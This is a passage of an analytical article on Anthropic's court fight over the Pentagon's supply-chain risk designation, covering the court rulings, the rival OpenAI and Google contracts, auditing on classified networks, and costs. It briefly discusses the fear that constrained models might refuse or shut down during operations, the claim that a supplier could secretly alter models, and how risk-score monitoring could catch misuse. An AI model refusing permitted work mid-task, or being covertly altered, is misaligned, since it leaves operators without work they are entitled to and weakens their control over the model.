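| Result | Designation set aside, along with the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors | Exclusion from Pentagon supply chain stays |

Much of the disagreement comes from the wording of the two laws. Congress wrote section 3252 because it feared that hostile actors would plant faulty or malicious code in military systems. Lin thought a company that openly argues about a contract is plainly not doing that, and that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by asking awkward questions or insisting on its terms. According to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions about section 3252 but considered the 2018 law broader.

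### What "manipulate" means

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that Anthropic shapes how Claude works by training it to avoid certain tasks, and that this training can deny users a function they want, as it had more than once when government users made requests. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function, and Katsas found nothing in it that requires a bad motive. He accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

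In response to the evidence that Anthropic cannot reach a model in use, the majority reasoned that the Pentagon will want new versions, because it cannot rely on systems that "remain trapped in amber", and that Anthropic shapes each version through training. The law also requires the secretary to determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The majority accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of investigating every use of Claude by every contractor. It worried that without such a break, constrained models might shut down and cause operations to fail, which Katsas called a "deeply sobering prospect", according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

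Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that it means deliberate subversion and deception. Anthropic had announced its restrictions openly and written them into its contracts. At the hearing in May, she had called the Pentagon's action "spectacular overreach", as Whitford (2026) reported in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

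The text allows both readings. Congress put "maliciously" before one verb but not before "manipulate", which supports the majority. However, "otherwise" suggests that manipulating is the same kind of act as sabotage, which supports Henderson. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe the threats it had in mind.

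Henderson makes the stronger argument about consequences. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. The majority's own examples of Anthropic's restrictions include Claude's refusal to help make biological weapons. If training a refusal into a model counts as manipulation, nearly every supplier of language models presents a covered risk, and the secretary can choose which of them to exclude. The secretary must still state in writing that the exclusion is necessary, but this is a weak limit if courts accept complete exclusion whenever checking would be slow and expensive.

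### Whether Anthropic was punished for speaking

The courts also disagreed about free speech, and the wording of the two laws does not explain that disagreement. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. She cited Hegseth's announcement, in which he accused the company of "arrogance", and Michael's memo, in which he gave its dealings with the press as one reason the risk had grown. The two prohibitions had been in force for two years without anyone calling them a security risk. Hegseth raised the designation only after the dispute became public, and the punishment came the day after Amodei's statement.

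The D.C. Circuit agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. This is also plausible, because Amodei had written and spoken about AI safety for years while the Pentagon kept buying Claude, and the relationship broke down over the refusal.

The courts differed partly because they were judging different actions. Lin considered the president's ban on use by any agency and Hegseth's order that contractors stop all business with Anthropic. The government admitted that no law authorised Hegseth's order. The D.C. Circuit considered only the exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, which is much easier to explain as a decision about a product. Anthropic's refusal probably explains why the Pentagon wanted to stop using Claude. It doesn't explain why the government tried to stop a defence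 contractor from using Claude for unrelated work. Anger at Anthropic's public stance seems the likelier reason for that.

In California, the government's lawyers made their case less credible by arguing that Anthropic might secretly alter its models regardless of the rights the contract gave the Pentagon. Lin took this to mean that Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by signing. If so, the refusal can't have been the whole reason for the designation.

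The courts also disagreed about procedure. Pentagon regulations call for the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that anyone had seriously considered milder measures, and saw no emergency that prevented the Pentagon from hearing Anthropic before acting. The D.C. Circuit thought the need to move quickly justified hearing the company afterwards. The majority thought any mistake about notice had done no harm, because the Pentagon had sent its supporting documents on 19 March, received a reply and refused to reconsider on 3 June.

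### Where the appeals stand

The D.C. Circuit had indicated its leaning on 8 April, when the same three judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reprints part of the order. The judges weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict". In a statement carried by Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, acting attorney general Todd Blanche called the order "a resounding victory for military readiness".

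On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, which still listed the case as open in mid-November. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that supporters of the request include Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary and CIA director. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to the request, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government appealed against Lin's March order, but both sides asked the appeals court there to wait for the D.C. Circuit.

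For now, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Anthropic's Claude out of its own systems and out of the work its contractors do for it, but it cannot stop those contractors from using Claude for other customers. Civilian agencies are free to buy Claude.

### What the other suppliers accepted

OpenAI and Google both signed with the Pentagon after Anthropic was blacklisted. Neither has published its full contract, so for OpenAI the comparison below relies on accounts by Barak and outside lawyers, and for Google on press reports and employees' statements. For Anthropic, it relies on the court record.

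| | Anthropic, until March 2026 | OpenAI, first version | OpenAI, after revision | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Most national security work | Lawful uses | Lawful uses, with some exceptions | Any lawful purpose |
| Firmly forbidden | Mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | Unclear | Some kinds of domestic mass surveillance | Apparently nothing |
| Looser wording | None known | Enough for Altman to call the deal "sloppy" | Unclear, as only part is public | Surveillance and autonomous weapons |
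| Who controls the safety filters | The Pentagon holds the risk scores, and the monitor cannot block prompts | OpenAI, according to its plans | OpenAI, according to its plans | Probably the Pentagon, on networks cut off from Google |
| Who can check how it is used | The Pentagon | OpenAI's engineers, in part | OpenAI's engineers, in part | The Pentagon |

If a contract forbids a use, the supplier can point to a breach and perhaps end the deal, but if it only says that nobody intends the use, the Pentagon can agree to it and change its plans later. A promise to obey the law adds little, because the Pentagon must obey the law anyway, and gaps in surveillance law are the reason Anthropic wanted a clause. Google's reportedly unenforceable wording on surveillance and weapons is closer to a statement of intent than to a prohibition.

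OpenAI's position is harder to judge. Bullock and Barak both thought its contract set a real limit on domestic surveillance. But on the day of the blacklisting, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's promised safeguards as "safety theater" in a staff memo that The Information later published. At the time, OpenAI had just taken his customer and had not yet revised the deal.

Anthropic had the strictest prohibitions but no way of knowing whether anyone followed them. OpenAI seems to have accepted weaker wording in return for more direct involvement, through its planned filters and engineers. If those plans work in classified settings, they may prevent more abuse than Anthropic's clauses would have.

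### Checking a promise on a classified network

In the court's account of the emails in the Anthropic dispute, Michael and Amodei argued about which uses to forbid, but apparently not about who would find out if a user ignored the prohibition.

A breach involving weapons is easier to notice than one involving surveillance. To put a language model in charge of a weapon, engineers have to connect it to sensors and a firing system and test the result, so people at several companies would probably learn of it. Surveillance may need only a database and a series of prompts. From outside, an analyst who asks Claude to summarise one American's movements, and then another's, looks like any other user.

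Someone with a security clearance, such as the Pentagon's inspector general or an auditor who reports to Congress, could check the records in the supplier's place. Claude Gov's risk scores would make this far less work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users send a million prompts in a month and 100 of them are improper. An auditor who read 1,000 prompts at random would have about a 10 percent chance of finding any improper ones. But if half of the improper prompts were among the 10,000 with the highest risk scores, and the auditor read 1,000 of those at random, the chance would be more than 99 percent.

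The Pentagon could allow such an audit without giving Anthropic any say over operations, because the auditor would work for the government and review prompts only afterwards. This would also address the complaint about phone calls in the middle of a battle. The weakness is that officials would have to appoint an auditor willing to embarrass them, and the Trump administration has been cutting offices of that kind.

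A prohibition has some value even if nobody can verify compliance. Military lawyers read contracts, and an analyst ordered to break one has written grounds to object to the order or report it. The Pentagon went to great lengths to get rid of two restrictions that Anthropic could not enforce, which suggests that the clauses had some force.

### Whether the refusal changed anything

There is no public evidence that the refusal changed how the US military uses AI. Nobody has shown that the Pentagon was using Claude for either forbidden purpose, or that it has since used another model for either. The any-lawful-use clause is still Pentagon policy, and Anthropic's rivals have accepted it.

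Trump's June directive responded more directly to the dispute, in the Pentagon's favour. It bars suppliers from disabling or changing a model without approval. This addresses Michael's original fear for every supplier, including the ones the Pentagon likes, and is a far more proportionate remedy than a blacklist.

OpenAI probably strengthened its contract partly because Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. Google signed two months after Anthropic was blacklisted, when it knew how a company might be punished for refusing, and got weaker terms than OpenAI had. Anthropic's refusal seems to have helped its rivals while the public was paying attention, but the blacklisting may have influenced them more after that attention faded.

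The Senate committee's draft rules on autonomous weapons resemble one of Anthropic's prohibitions, but they come largely from the Pentagon's own directive, so the senators could have written them without Anthropic. The draft does less about domestic surveillance, where the gap in the law is larger and Anthropic's argument was more original.

The lawsuit may have the largest effect, though not the one Anthropic wanted. Before March, hardly anyone had tested whether the 2018 law could be used against an American company over an open disagreement about a contract. The D.C. Circuit has now ruled that it can. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Unless the full court or the Supreme Court reverses the ruling, future defence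 secretaries will have a stronger negotiating position than Hegseth had in February.

### What it cost

Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with doubts. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

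The actual loss is probably smaller than the forecast, because Lin suspended the widest measures within a month. Government lawyers pointed to reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing. Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after her order and could not show what would have happened without it. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic still put the lost business in the billions. The D.C. Circuit's ruling may add to the loss. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers from Blank Rome advise contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, even though the ruling does not require that.

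The dispute also hurt the Pentagon, which had to order its staff, in the first week of a war, to remove a model that its leaders admired and that was deeply embedded in its systems. Other parts of the government were reluctant to do without Anthropic. In April the company introduced Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, and news reports said that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to use it. White House officials discussed further collaboration with the company.

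Lin thought nobody who really feared sabotage would behave like this. The government could reply that using a model to look for software flaws is different from relying on it in combat, where a refusal might be fatal. The distinction is fair, but it supports limiting particular uses of Claude, not the permanent government-wide ban that Trump announced.

Other suppliers can now estimate what a refusal would cost them. Anthropic lost an agreement worth at most $200 million over two years, but the designation put billions at risk. When a company stood to lose only the contract, it could accept that loss and tell the Pentagon that its model was unfit for a particular job. Now that it might lose its other customers too, it has a strong reason to sign, even if its engineers know from testing that the model is not ready.
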